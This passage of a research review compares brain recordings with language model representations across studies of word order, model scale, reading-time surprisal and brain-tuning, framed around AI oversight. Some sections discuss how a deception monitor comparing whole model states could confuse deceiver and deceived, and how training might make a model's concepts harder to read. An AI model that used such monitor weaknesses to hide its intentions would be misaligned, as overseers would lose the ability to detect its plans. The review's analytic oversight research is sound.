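|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate each pair | – | 0.838 |
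| People's ratings | about 0 | – |

A negative correlation means that the pairs a model represents as more alike tend to be less alike in the brain. Transformers did much better than averaged words, and the role model did significantly better than transformers. The role model and the graph did not differ significantly.

The study clearly shows that brain similarities don't follow word overlap in these sentences, but its evidence for the graph is weaker. A correlation of 0.070 leaves nearly all of the variation in brain similarities unexplained. The graph also matched the visual cortex better than any other region, although early visual areas aren't expected to track who did what to whom. Some of its success may therefore come from how the sentences looked on the screen. However, the ranking of the four approaches stayed the same after a control for similarity in the visual cortex, and after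 another for the tendency of long sentences to evoke similar activity whatever they mean.

A bigger difficulty is that people's ratings hardly correlated with the brain similarities. The ratings were consistent, with a reliability of 0.954 on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared many closely related sentences while the people in the scanner read one at a time. If the brain similarities don't follow people's judgements of similarity in meaning, a model's failure to match them is weaker evidence that the model represents meaning wrongly.

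The gap between people and transformers is smaller in the ratings. Swapped sentences were more similar in the OpenAI embeddings than in people's judgements, and slightly less similar in the role model.

If deeper layers combined words in an increasingly brain-like way, the correlation for the 918 pairs should rise with depth. In Llama 3, the correlation was strongly negative in the first two layers, slightly positive in the next two, and then moderately negative and nearly constant in the rest. Sentence length and visual appearance seem to dominate the earliest layers, so even the brief rise may have little to do with structure.

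### Why stories hide the difference

The same experiment shows that mixing easy and hard sentence pairs can hide the problem. Across all 5,778 pairs, transformers and averaged words differed by only 0.001 in how well they fitted the brain. On the 918 harder pairs, whose two sentences came from the same set, transformers fitted better by 0.159. The other 84 per cent of pairs combine sentences from different sets, which any model can tell apart by their vocabulary.

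Natural stories resemble the easier pairs. Dolan (2026) explains in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, a report on the study, that different meanings in such stories usually come with different words. Who did what is also usually clear from the words themselves. A story with a dog, a man and a bite is usually about a dog that bit someone, so an encoding model can predict the brain's response to that event without information about word order. The speaker in an ordinary podcast also has little reason to describe an event and then repeat it with the roles reversed.

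Contextual embeddings can predict brain responses to a story better than static ones, but this is weak evidence about sentence structure because context also separates the senses of ambiguous words. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this separation of senses may explain much of the advantage of transformers in earlier studies.

### The case for a shared code

Nastase, Zada and colleagues argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (*Neuron*, 2026) that the similarities between brains and language models extend beyond vocabulary. In their view, both represent language as patterns of activity across many units, with no single unit standing for one concept or rule. Context changes these patterns, and meaning depends on the distances and directions between them.

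They support this with several kinds of evidence. Single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features and are sensitive to context, much like the units in a language model. In brain imaging, the same areas respond to both grammar and word meaning. In about 100 hours of recorded conversation, embeddings from the speech model Whisper predicted brain activity far better than speech-sound categories and parts of speech did. Many electrodes responded to both speech and meaning.

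Nastase and colleagues think that people and models learn a dense set of conventions from experience, and that these can produce rule-like behaviour without explicit rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued instead that the mind must use something like algebra, with a rule "X loves Y" whose slots accept any name, because anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Nastase and colleagues reply that what fills the slots matters, since "Tyler loves pancakes" makes sense and "pancakes love Tyler" doesn't.

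The word-order results don't refute this, because two systems can both use distributed patterns and still give different weight to roles. But Nastase and colleagues also claim that brains and models converge on a similar geometry. Representational similarity analysis compares geometries directly, and on sentences that differ mainly in structure, the geometries did not match.

Their paper contains a possible answer. They distrust tightly controlled experiments because results from isolated sentences often fail to generalise to ordinary language, where context supplies much of the meaning. The *eLife* reviewers of the word-order study called its evidence solid but also noted how controlled the sentences were. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain everyday comprehension, but it matters less for oversight, because an overseer needs a tool that also works when the words themselves don't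 reveal the roles.

### What a match can show about mechanism

In *No country for old linguists*, a reply to Nastase and colleagues, Murphy (2026) accepts their criticism of theories that assign each linguistic function to a separate part of the brain. He argues that a match between brain and model can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but can't identify the mechanism by itself.

Two programs can share content but work differently. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 in turn, while another computes $100 \times 101 / 2$. Both start with 100 and end with 5,050, so a comparison would find shared content. Finding the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10 inside a program would be evidence that it does not use the formula, but would not settle whether it counted up with a loop or looked the totals up in a table.

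Nastase and colleagues agree that a successful encoding model doesn't, on its own, show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm, and they describe their claim about a shared format as narrower. Murphy objects that their conclusion goes further, since it attributes the success of language models to the principles that govern brains and calls the result a "fully mechanistic model". The phrase is true of the language model, because researchers can inspect every step of its computation. It is true of the brain only if the brain shares those steps, which the encoding results can't establish.

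Some match is also unavoidable. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), two systems that behave alike must represent some of the same features, so it is unclear how close a match must be to show that they compute in the same way. Zhang and colleagues still consider the match useful for narrowing down theories, while Yang and colleagues think it reveals less about shared computation than researchers had assumed.

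A brain and a language model could both represent the roles in a sentence, or who did what to whom, using different mechanisms. A 2015 imaging study that Dolan describes found that neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately track the agent and the recipient of an action. A transformer could instead use its attention operation to link each verb to its agent.

### Role information in a small part of the model

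Fodor and colleagues stress that their results don't show that transformers lack role information. GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than those of any other method, and GPT-4 also supplied the role labels for the model that best fitted the brain. The information may be in a part of the embedding that has little effect on overall similarity.

Suppose an embedding consists of 1,000 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and 20 of them record who did what to whom. Swapping the roles in a sentence flips those 20 and leaves the other 980 unchanged, so the cosine similarity is $(980 - 20)/1000 = 0.96$. The two sentences are almost identical by this measure, but anyone who knew which 20 numbers to read could always tell them apart. The brain-predictive subspace that Paris and Finn found is a similarly small part of the embedding.

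In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden role information in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They first compared "the lawyer saved the author" with "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. In all four models, the sentence with the same grammar was closer to the original, but people judged the sentence with the same roles to be more similar.

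The researchers then trained classifiers to tell whether the roles in two sentences were the same or reversed. They used 1,200 sentences with 12 different grammatical structures, and tested each classifier on structures absent from its training. Classifiers based on the models' embeddings were mostly less than 60 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. But a classifier based on one of BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, was 79 per cent accurate. The researchers did not test the attention heads of any other model.

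The low scores for embeddings are hard to interpret. Denning and colleagues describe their classifiers as linear, but a linear classifier could get at most 75 per cent of these test pairs right. The pairs come in groups of four made from the same four sentences, two with matching roles and two with reversed roles. A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each sentence, so the matching pairs must have the same total score as the reversed pairs. It therefore can't place both matching pairs above a threshold and both reversed pairs below it. Since some reported accuracies exceed 75 per cent, the method must have included another step. Testing directly whether a classifier can identify which noun is the agent would be simpler, and might reveal role information that this comparison missed.

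Even if a classifier succeeded, the model might not use the information the classifier reads. Nastase and colleagues make this point about grammar in language models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem in small models, with up to 57 million parameters, where some units came to respond selectively to particular roles during ordinary training. Switching off the units that responded to agents made the smaller models perform worse but the larger ones perform better, so a unit that is easy to label doesn't always help the model.

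*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replaces the subject or object in a language model's encoding of simple sentences.

### Why roles matter for oversight

Judging a model's intentions depends heavily on knowing who does what to whom. "The assistant hid the error from the user" describes a reason to stop the assistant, while "the user hid the error from the assistant" does not. Both sentences are about hiding, errors and users, so features for these topics could be equally active in both.

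A monitor that compares a model's whole state with stored examples of deception could easily confuse the deceiver with the deceived, because reversing the roles may hardly change the similarity. A monitor that detects roles from the part of the model that represents them could avoid this mistake. Brain scores from ordinary stories don't help much in finding that part, because an encoding model can score well without it. Role-swapped sentences would be a better test, especially those in which the agent is the participant less likely to perform the action.

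## Whether the match holds as models grow stronger

Much of the brain evidence comes from weak models such as GPT-2 XL, so its value to an overseer depends on whether the match persists in far more capable models. Researchers have compared models that differ in size, training, benchmark scores and the amount of preceding text they receive. These tend to increase together, so a study must hold some fixed to find out which affect the match.

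### Twelve models of similar size

*Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain* (Mischler, Li and colleagues, 2024) held size fixed by comparing 12 open models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. Eight epilepsy patients listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and dialogue, and 707 of their electrodes responded to speech. The researchers reduced each layer's embeddings to 500 dimensions and used them to predict activity at those electrodes in the tenth of a second around the middle of each word.

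A model's capability was its average score on tests of reading comprehension and common sense, which ranged from 0.511 for Galactica to 0.686 for Mistral 7B. More capable models predicted brain activity better ($r$ = 0.92), and the layers that predicted it best came earlier in those models ($r$ = −0.81).

To compare hierarchies, Mischler and colleagues sorted the electrodes into groups by their distance from the primary auditory cortex, in steps of 10 millimetres. They rescaled each electrode's brain scores to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, averaged them within each group, and found the centre of mass:

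$$c_b = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, s_{b\ell}}{\sum_\ell s_{b\ell}}$$

Here $s_{b\ell}$ is the average rescaled score of layer $\ell$ in group $b$. If layers 8, 16 and 24 scored 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and all other layers scored zero, the centre would be at layer 16. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would move it to about layer 19. A model's hierarchy score is the correlation between these centres and the groups' distances from the auditory cortex.

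More capable models had higher hierarchy scores ($r$ = 0.79). The correlation was similar in each half of the patients, and slightly stronger when the researchers ordered the electrodes by response time instead of distance. This supports the map claim, but the hierarchy score, like the lag-layer correlation, measures how steadily the centres move, not how far.

The researchers also measured the role of context. They first limited the models to the most recent 1 to 100 tokens, and found that capability and hierarchy score were significantly correlated only when the models received at least 50 tokens. They then measured how much a model's embeddings changed when it received the full text instead of a single token. Models whose embeddings changed more had higher brain scores ($r$ = 0.84) and tended to be more capable ($r$ = 0.66). Context improved predictions more in the inferior frontal gyrus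 than in auditory areas.

The shuffled splits that Nastase criticised could have contributed to these results. Embeddings with a lot of context change slowly from one word to the next, so they may benefit most from such splits. That could produce a correlation between context and brain score even if the brain used context quite differently.

The 12 models also give less evidence than 12 independent cases would. Five of them score between 0.51 and 0.60 on the benchmarks and the other seven between 0.64 and 0.69, so much of the correlation could come from the gap between an older, weaker group and a newer one. Two of the stronger models, LeoLM and XwinLM, are further-trained versions of a third, Llama 2. The models differ in both training data and methods, so the study can't show which difference made the better ones more brain-like.

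### Larger models trained on the same text

In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (2026), Hong, Wang and colleagues instead varied model size, using the podcast recordings and models from four families with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Unlike Mischler and colleagues, they used contiguous splits.

Brain scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, levelled off at about 7 billion parameters, and fell for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. To control for the longer embeddings of larger models, the researchers reduced every embedding to the same number of dimensions. The scores were much lower, but the trend remained.

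Hong and colleagues tried to separate size from training data by examining four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. The larger models again scored higher, though the improvement over the smallest model was significant at only about a third of the 160 electrodes. This comparison doesn't fully isolate size, because the largest model splits text into tokens differently. Larger models also have more layers, and the researchers took each electrode's highest score across all layers, which favours deeper models.

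In the smallest GPT-Neo model, the scores peaked about three quarters of the way through its 12 layers, around layer 9. In the largest, the scores for most electrodes peaked in the first quarter of its 44 layers, at layer 11 at the latest. The best match therefore came after a similar number of layers in both models, leaving about three layers in the smallest and more than 30 in the largest.

Hong and colleagues suggest that early layers build a rich representation of the text and later ones specialise in predicting the next word. The extra layers of a large model may therefore contain representations that differ more and more from those in the brain. Other research indicates that large models don't make full use of their depth, so the extra layers may instead do little. An overseer needs to know which explanation is right, because if the representations do diverge, much of a large model's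 processing could happen in layers beyond those that best match the brain.

The order of brain areas was also less clear in the largest model. In the smallest model, electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus peaked at earlier layers than those in the inferior frontal gyrus, as the map claim predicts. In the largest model, this pattern was absent across the full set of electrodes but reappeared when the researchers kept only those that peaked in the first half of the layers. The average peak depths of these electrodes ranged from 22 per cent in the middle superior temporal gyrus to 37 per cent in BA44, but the standard deviations within areas were 10 to 18 percentage points, so the areas overlapped heavily.

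This seems to contradict Mischler and colleagues, who found a clearer hierarchy in better models. However, they compared models of the same size, included electrodes in the primary auditory cortex, and used the centre of mass of the layer scores rather than the single best layer. When many neighbouring layers score almost equally, the best layer can vary erratically while the centre of mass shifts smoothly. Calculating both measures on both sets of recordings would show whether the disagreement is real.

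### Size and context in ten hours of audiobooks

In an MEG study of audiobook listeners, Raugel and colleagues found that language model layers match brain activity in order, and they also tested what produces that order. The number of models is given as 17 in the abstract of their conference paper and 22 in another version.

To isolate the effect of size, Raugel and colleagues used eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, that were trained on the same data in the same way. They reduced every layer's embeddings to 50 dimensions. The correlation between layer depth and timing rose from 0.44, which was not significant, in the smallest model to 0.96 in the largest. The smallest model has only six layers, so the nine depths they sampled must include some layers twice. Part of its low score could therefore come from having few layers rather than few parameters.

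In their test of context, the order disappeared when Llama 3.2 had no preceding words. This test is cleaner because it varies only the context and keeps the model the same. Beyond about 50 words, adding context improved the order much more slowly.

The table summarises how the three studies separate the possible causes:

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
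| Mischler and colleagues, 12 models | benchmark scores | approximate size, number of layers | training data and methods |
| Hong and colleagues, GPT-Neo | size | training text | number of layers, tokens |
| Raugel and colleagues, Pythia | size | training text and method | number of layers |
| Raugel and colleagues, Llama 3.2 | context length | the entire model | information about position in the text |

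Better prediction doesn't fully explain the order. Among models given different amounts of context, those that predicted the next word more accurately also had a clearer order, but this didn't hold among models of different sizes. The order was also present for the quarter of words to which Llama 3 8B gave the lowest probability ($r$ = 0.83).

BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read text in both directions, had brain scores comparable to those of newer models, but the order of their layers did not significantly match the order of processing in the brain. A model can therefore share content with the brain without building it up in the same sequence, and this might also be true of a future model trained in a new way.

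At the top of the range, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored only slightly higher than the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Raugel and colleagues interpret this as a plateau. But a correlation can't exceed 1, and the average across their nine main models was already 0.99. With scores this high, the measure could reveal a clear breakdown in the order, but not whether a much stronger model is more brain-like than these.

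### Outgrowing the language network

Researchers can also compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model by testing it at different points in training, since it gains abilities while its size and design stay the same. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight Pythia models at 34 points in training, from no text to about 300 billion tokens. They used five sets of brain recordings and held out entire topics or stories where they could.

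AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the 128 units in each model that most strongly responded more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words, the same contrast neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network. They then predicted brain activity from those units alone. With the number of units fixed, larger models no longer matched the brain better, and the average score fell as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

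The researchers also distinguished two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowing the rules of language, such as which verb form goes with a plural subject. Functional competence is using language to reason about the world, and they measured it with tests of science knowledge, common sense and social reasoning.

Brain scores, which measure the models' match with the language network, rose sharply after about 128 million tokens and peaked by about 8 billion, less than 3 per cent of the way through training. They then stayed about the same or declined slightly. Formal competence levelled off at a similar stage, but functional competence kept improving.

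*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) also found that at about this stage, around 10 billion tokens, models became noticeably better at predicting activity in the left hemisphere than in the right, just as they acquired formal competence. The language network is mostly on the left, so this makes it more likely that the early gains reflect language itself.

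The result matters for oversight because the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as planning and reasoning about people, are functional. If they develop after the match has levelled off, we may learn nothing from a good brain score about how the model represents them. But AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the models only with the language network. They point out that reasoning and thinking about other minds rely on other brain networks, which models might match better later in training.

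The recordings may also be unable to show improvement. In a second model family, SmolLM2, the average normalised score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 as training went from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. That average combines very different results across datasets. Scores for the short passages in the Pereira data were close to 1, the estimated ceiling, so they had little room to rise. Understanding a story requires much more functional competence than reading a short passage, but the encoding models barely predicted brain activity during one collection of spoken stories, where scores never exceeded 0.05.

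The match may also plateau early because the scores depend mostly on simple features. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length, position and static word meanings accounted for most of GPT-2 XL's score on the Pereira data. A model can learn such features early in training, and its score would then level off even if it kept learning other things.

The results of AlKhamissi and colleagues are also in tension with those of Mischler and colleagues, since both studies used the common-sense tests PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Among the 12 models Mischler and colleagues studied, those with higher scores matched the brain better, but the Pythia models' scores kept rising after their match had stopped improving. The studies may differ because they covered different brain areas, or because AlKhamissi and colleagues used 128 units while Mischler and colleagues used 500 dimensions per layer.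 If a large model spreads language over more units, 128 of them will capture less of what it shares with the brain. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues report that selecting more units hardly changed the ranking of the models.

### A newer Llama that matches less well

A newer model in the same family can also match the brain less well than its predecessor. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) used rhythm to study sentence structure. Twenty-six native Chinese speakers with electrodes in their brains heard four syllables per second. Every two syllables formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, as in "old dogs chase cats". Brain activity that repeats once per second therefore tracks sentences, and activity that repeats twice per second tracks phrases. The researchers used a version with scrambled word order as a control.

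The researchers gave six language models the same kind of text and treated each syllable as a quarter of a second. They selected the model units that followed the sentence or phrase rhythm, then compared those units' patterns of similarity with those of the brain electrodes. The scores for sentences and the left hemisphere were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.654 |
| Llama 2 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.644 |
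| GLM-4 | 0.630 |
| Gemma | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.514 |

Gemma improved from one version to the next, while Llama got worse, and the results for phrases were similar. An and colleagues attribute Llama's decline to its training data, which included more code, reasoning, multilingual text and synthetic text. They didn't test this explanation. Doing so would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text.

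The method may also have lowered Llama 3.1's score. Each score is an average of the 100 strongest correlations between model units and electrodes. The share of units that followed the rhythms, measured in the layer with the most such units, fell from 11 per cent in Llama 2 to 4.5 per cent in Llama 3.1. With fewer units to choose from, the 100 strongest correlations are usually weaker, even if the typical unit matches equally well. This can't fully explain the lower score, because the share also fell from Gemma to Gemma 2, but Gemma 2's score was higher.

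The study also found that in all six models, including the newer ones, phrase and sentence units were concentrated in the same layers. In the brain, by contrast, electrodes that tracked phrases were most common near the auditory cortex, while those that tracked sentences became more common in higher areas.

### Reading times and surprisal

Experiments on reading give clearer evidence that stronger models can become less like people. Readers spend longer on unexpected words, so a model's surprisal, which is higher for words the model gives a lower probability, predicts reading times. Better language models used to predict reading times more accurately. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reviews a series of studies in which this trend reversed. Models that were larger, or trained on more than about 2 billion tokens, predicted reading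 times less well.

Rare words account for part of the reversal. Suppose a small model gives an unusual name a probability of one in a thousand, and a large model, which has learned more about the subject, gives it one in fifty. The surprisal falls from about 10 bits to under 6, but a reader without that knowledge still slows down just as much.

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend largely on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They used eye-tracking data from 470 people reading 55 short passages. Surprisal based on single words or pairs of words predicted reading times better than surprisal based on sequences of three to five words. During training, the Pythia models' surprisal predicted reading times best at about the point when it most resembled these simple statistics.

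The timing of eye movements makes the proposal plausible. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, and must start planning the next eye movement before they have fully understood what they just read. If the proposal is right, large models may fit worse because the predictions that guide eye movements are shallow, and the worse fit wouldn't show that readers and large models understand the text differently.

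The effect extends beyond eye movements to fMRI data. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, compared surprisal from 17 models on two sets of fMRI recordings. Surprisal from larger models predicted both sets significantly less accurately, although the trend for one of them, the Pereira data, was not significant when the researchers averaged across participants.

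Surprisal from a large model can predict the brain worse while its embeddings predict the brain better. This can happen because a large model may contain everything the brain recordings reflect, along with much that people don't know. A regression on embeddings can ignore the extra knowledge, but surprisal depends on all of it. A brain score based on embeddings can therefore stay stable or rise even if the model as a whole becomes less human-like.

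Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found evidence for this explanation by calculating next-word probabilities from a model's internal layers as well as its last one. Probabilities from the internal layers of larger models fitted human data at least as well as those from smaller models. Earlier layers fitted quick eye movements best, and later layers fitted slower measures, including the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Larger models still seem to form human-like predictions in their internal layers, even though their final output is less human-like.

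The cause of the reversal is unsettled. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that large models had already seen the test passages during training. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese readers published in October, still treats the cause as an open problem. It lists errors on particular kinds of words as another possible cause. Larger models tend to underestimate how long people spend on names and overestimate how long they spend on words such as "the" and "of". The paper also suggests that the trend may depend on genre.

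### From the tested models to the frontier

The largest models in these comparisons have about 70 billion parameters, but most are much smaller, and many date from 2023 or earlier. Training is a more important difference between these models and the frontier models of late 2026 than size, which developers mostly don't disclose. Developers now follow the initial training on text with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose versions of Llama 2 from before any reinforcement learning, and none of the studies of size and capability described above tests a model trained to reason at length.

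A stronger model that reads a story will probably still contain information that predicts a listener's brain activity, because the match has appeared in many model families and designs, and the largest models tested lost little of it. But the match will probably occupy a smaller share of the model. If the number of directions that predict brain activity stays near the 20 that Paris and Finn found, they will make up a smaller fraction of the embeddings as embeddings get longer. If the best match still comes after roughly ten layers, most of a deep model's layers will come after it.

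The evidence is much less informative about how a model represents its own plans. In every brain study above, people listened to or read language, and the models processed the same text with no goal to pursue. When a frontier model works on a task for hours, its representation of an obstacle or a supervisor may depend on what was rewarded in training.

Layer order is also a weaker guide to the order of a model's reasoning when that reasoning spans many tokens. The hierarchy in these studies describes the processing between one word's arrival and the prediction of the next. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs through all its layers for each token and feeds the results of earlier passes into later ones. An early layer late in the argument can therefore use conclusions that took thousands of tokens to reach. Even a perfect match between layers and stages of word processing would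 not show an overseer where in the reasoning the model formed a plan.

For most frontier models, only the companies that own them could measure brain scores, but outside researchers could start with open models. They could compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same stories and brain recordings, which would keep its size, number of layers and initial training text fixed. If the brain score stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed greatly, the score would be a poor guide to the changes an overseer most needs to detect.

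## Training models towards and away from brain data

Almost all the models described so far learned from text or sound alone, and researchers compared them with brain recordings afterwards. Such comparisons can't show whether the match contributes to a model's abilities, because it might just be a by-product of the training that produces them. To find out, researchers have altered how closely models match brain recordings and looked at what else changed.

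### Teaching models to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) further trained three small language models (BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2) so that they predicted brain activity poorly. The brain data were fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme.

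During this training, each model had two outputs. One predicted words as usual. The other was a linear regression that tried to predict the brain images from the model's internal state. In ordinary training, every part of a network changes in the direction that reduces the error. Merlin and Toneva placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the regression and the model, which flips that direction for the model only. The regression therefore kept learning to predict the brain, while the model changed in whatever way made this harder. In effect, the model minimised

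$$0.1\,L_{\text{word}} + 10 \cdot \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} r_v^2$$

where $L_{\text{word}}$ is the error in predicting words and $r_v$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in voxel $v$. The square is important. A model that predicted the exact opposite of the brain's activity would have a correlation of −1, but it would contain as much information about the brain as a model with a correlation of 1. Squaring makes zero the lowest possible value.

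Merlin and Toneva trained a control model in the same way, but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the text. They compared the two models only if both predicted words about equally well and the model trained with the unshuffled images had a significantly lower brain score. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight readers met these conditions.

They then tested the models on more than 200 data sets from a benchmark called Holmes. Each test checks whether a simple classifier can read some linguistic property from a model's internal states, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. A model won a data set if its score was significantly higher over six runs of the classifier. The control models won more often overall:

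| Model and recordings | Overall loss from reducing the match | Areas with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | significant | syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning, discourse |
| BERT, *Moth* | significant | syntax, semantics |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | significant | syntax, semantics |
| Llama, *Moth* | significant | syntax, morphology |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | not quite significant ($p$ = 0.055) | none |
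| GPT-2, *Moth* | inconsistent | none |

Losses were most common in syntax and semantics, but averaged over all six combinations, the loss was not significant in any single area. The last row is a weak test because the training significantly lowered the brain score for only three of the six readers.

The paper concludes that reducing the match "substantially impairs" performance, but a count of wins doesn't measure how much performance drops. A model that scored 80.5 on every data set would win every comparison with one that scored 80.0, provided scores varied little between runs.

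### Did the training remove more than the match?

The control rules out extra training alone as the cause of the losses, but not the more ordinary explanation that the training erased useful information about the text. When brain images and text belong together, the regression can find real patterns, for example that activity in some voxels rises during passages about people. The reversed signal then pushes the model to erase the information that identifies those passages. Shuffled images leave few patterns to find, so the control model has little to erase.

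Guo and colleagues found that semantic features account for much of the brain score. Training a model to suppress everything that predicts brain activity must therefore also suppress much of its information about meaning. The model would then do worse on tests of semantics even if resemblance to a brain had no importance in itself.

A stricter control would erase an equal amount of information without using brain data. For instance, the regression could predict random mixtures of the words' static embeddings, chosen to be as easy to predict as the brain images. If this harmed the models just as much, the damage would not be specific to brain data. Merlin and Toneva don't report such a control.

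They argue that the match is necessary for linguistic competence. However, the altered models still predicted words about as well as the controls, so a strong match doesn't seem necessary for the task the models originally learned. This check used held-out parts of the same short texts, and a small difference could have gone undetected.

The Holmes tests also measure what a classifier can extract from the internal states, which may differ from what the model can do. The altered models may have kept some of the information in a form that simple classifiers can't extract. If so, the result is worrying for oversight, because further training could make a model's concepts harder to read without making the model worse at its task.

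### Brain-tuning

Brain-tuning instead trains a model so that its internal states predict brain recordings better. Merlin and Toneva did this by removing the reversal layer. The brain-tuned models beat the shuffled controls in all six combinations of model and recordings, but they clearly beat the original models in only four. Part of their advantage over the controls may therefore exist because the extra training harmed the controls.

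Most work on brain-tuning uses speech models. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tuned Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound, each with about 90 million parameters. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories (6.4 hours in total), and tuned a separate copy of each model for each person.

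For every brain image, the speech model received the preceding 16 seconds of sound. A linear layer converted the average of the speech model's outputs into predictions for 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, and training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and recorded activity. Training also changed the speech model's layers, which stay fixed in an ordinary encoding model.

Brain scores in the language regions rose by about 30 per cent for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on a story kept out of training. They did not rise significantly for Whisper, or in the primary auditory cortex for any of the models. Tuning on shuffled recordings or on the internal states of a larger speech model lowered the scores.

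Moussa and colleagues also tested how far the match depended on simple sound features. They removed these features from the models' internal states and calculated the percentage drop in brain score:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}}$$

$R$ is the percentage by which a score falls when speech sounds are removed, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.12 gives an $R$ of 60 per cent. Brain-tuning reduced $R$ in the language regions for all three models, so the match between model and brain there relied less on sound.

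The tuned models also got better at recognising speech and at identifying words, speech sounds and types of sentence, though not consistently at recognising emotions. Whisper improved substantially on these tasks even though its brain score hardly changed, so models can get better at them without a higher brain score.

Some of the benefit of brain-tuning may also be available without brain data. In another comparison, the researchers tuned the speech models to imitate the internal states of GPT-2 and Llama 2. This helped the models identify speech sounds and sentence types, the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most.

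*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) later extended the method by tuning models on recordings from several people at once. This made the models better at predicting brain activity in people whose recordings were not in the training data.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) tuned a speech model on fMRI from three people who each heard about 18 to 20 hours of stories. The tuned model predicted the podcast ECoG recordings better than the original, although those recordings came from different people and a different story. Tuning reduced the unexplained signal by 1.2 per cent for changes slower than one cycle every four seconds, and by 0.6 per cent for faster ones. The gains are small, but they show that the model learned something that isn't specific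 to one person or one scanner.

Training a model on a useful task can also improve its match to the brain. *Training Language Models to Summarize Narratives Improves Brain Alignment* (Aw and Toneva, 2022) compared four language models before and after training on summaries of book chapters. The training used no brain data, but it made the models better at predicting the brain activity of the eight *Harry Potter* readers. It did not make them better at predicting words, so word prediction can't explain the gain. The improvement appeared only when the models received at least 20 words of text, and it was larger for the names of characters than for words about emotions or movement. This suggests that training on a task that requires keeping track of characters can extend the match to information about them.

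### Models as laboratory organisms

In the June 2026 essay *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models as they treat mice or fruit flies. Scientists build a traditional computational model to test a particular hypothesis, so they know its mechanism from the start. But nobody designed the mechanisms in a language model, so researchers must first discover them, and they can't do that from a brain score alone.

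Toneva's main example is a language model that had processed only text but could predict activity in the auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a written word's length partly indicates how it sounds. When her group located and disrupted the information about word length inside the model, the model could no longer predict auditory activity. The intervention showed that the correlation depended on word length rather than on shared processing of sound.

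Toneva sees brain-tuning as a way to produce better model organisms for laboratory study. She reports that tuned models follow the brain's processing hierarchy more closely than untuned ones, a conclusion also stated in the title of *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025). She acknowledges that tuning a large model requires more brain data than a single study usually provides.

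She wants to use models to learn about brains, while an overseer needs to learn about the models themselves. The perturbation method could help with both, but the word-length experiment measured only the effect on predictions of brain activity. An overseer would need to measure the effect on the model's decisions, which requires no brain recordings.

### The case for brain data in AI safety

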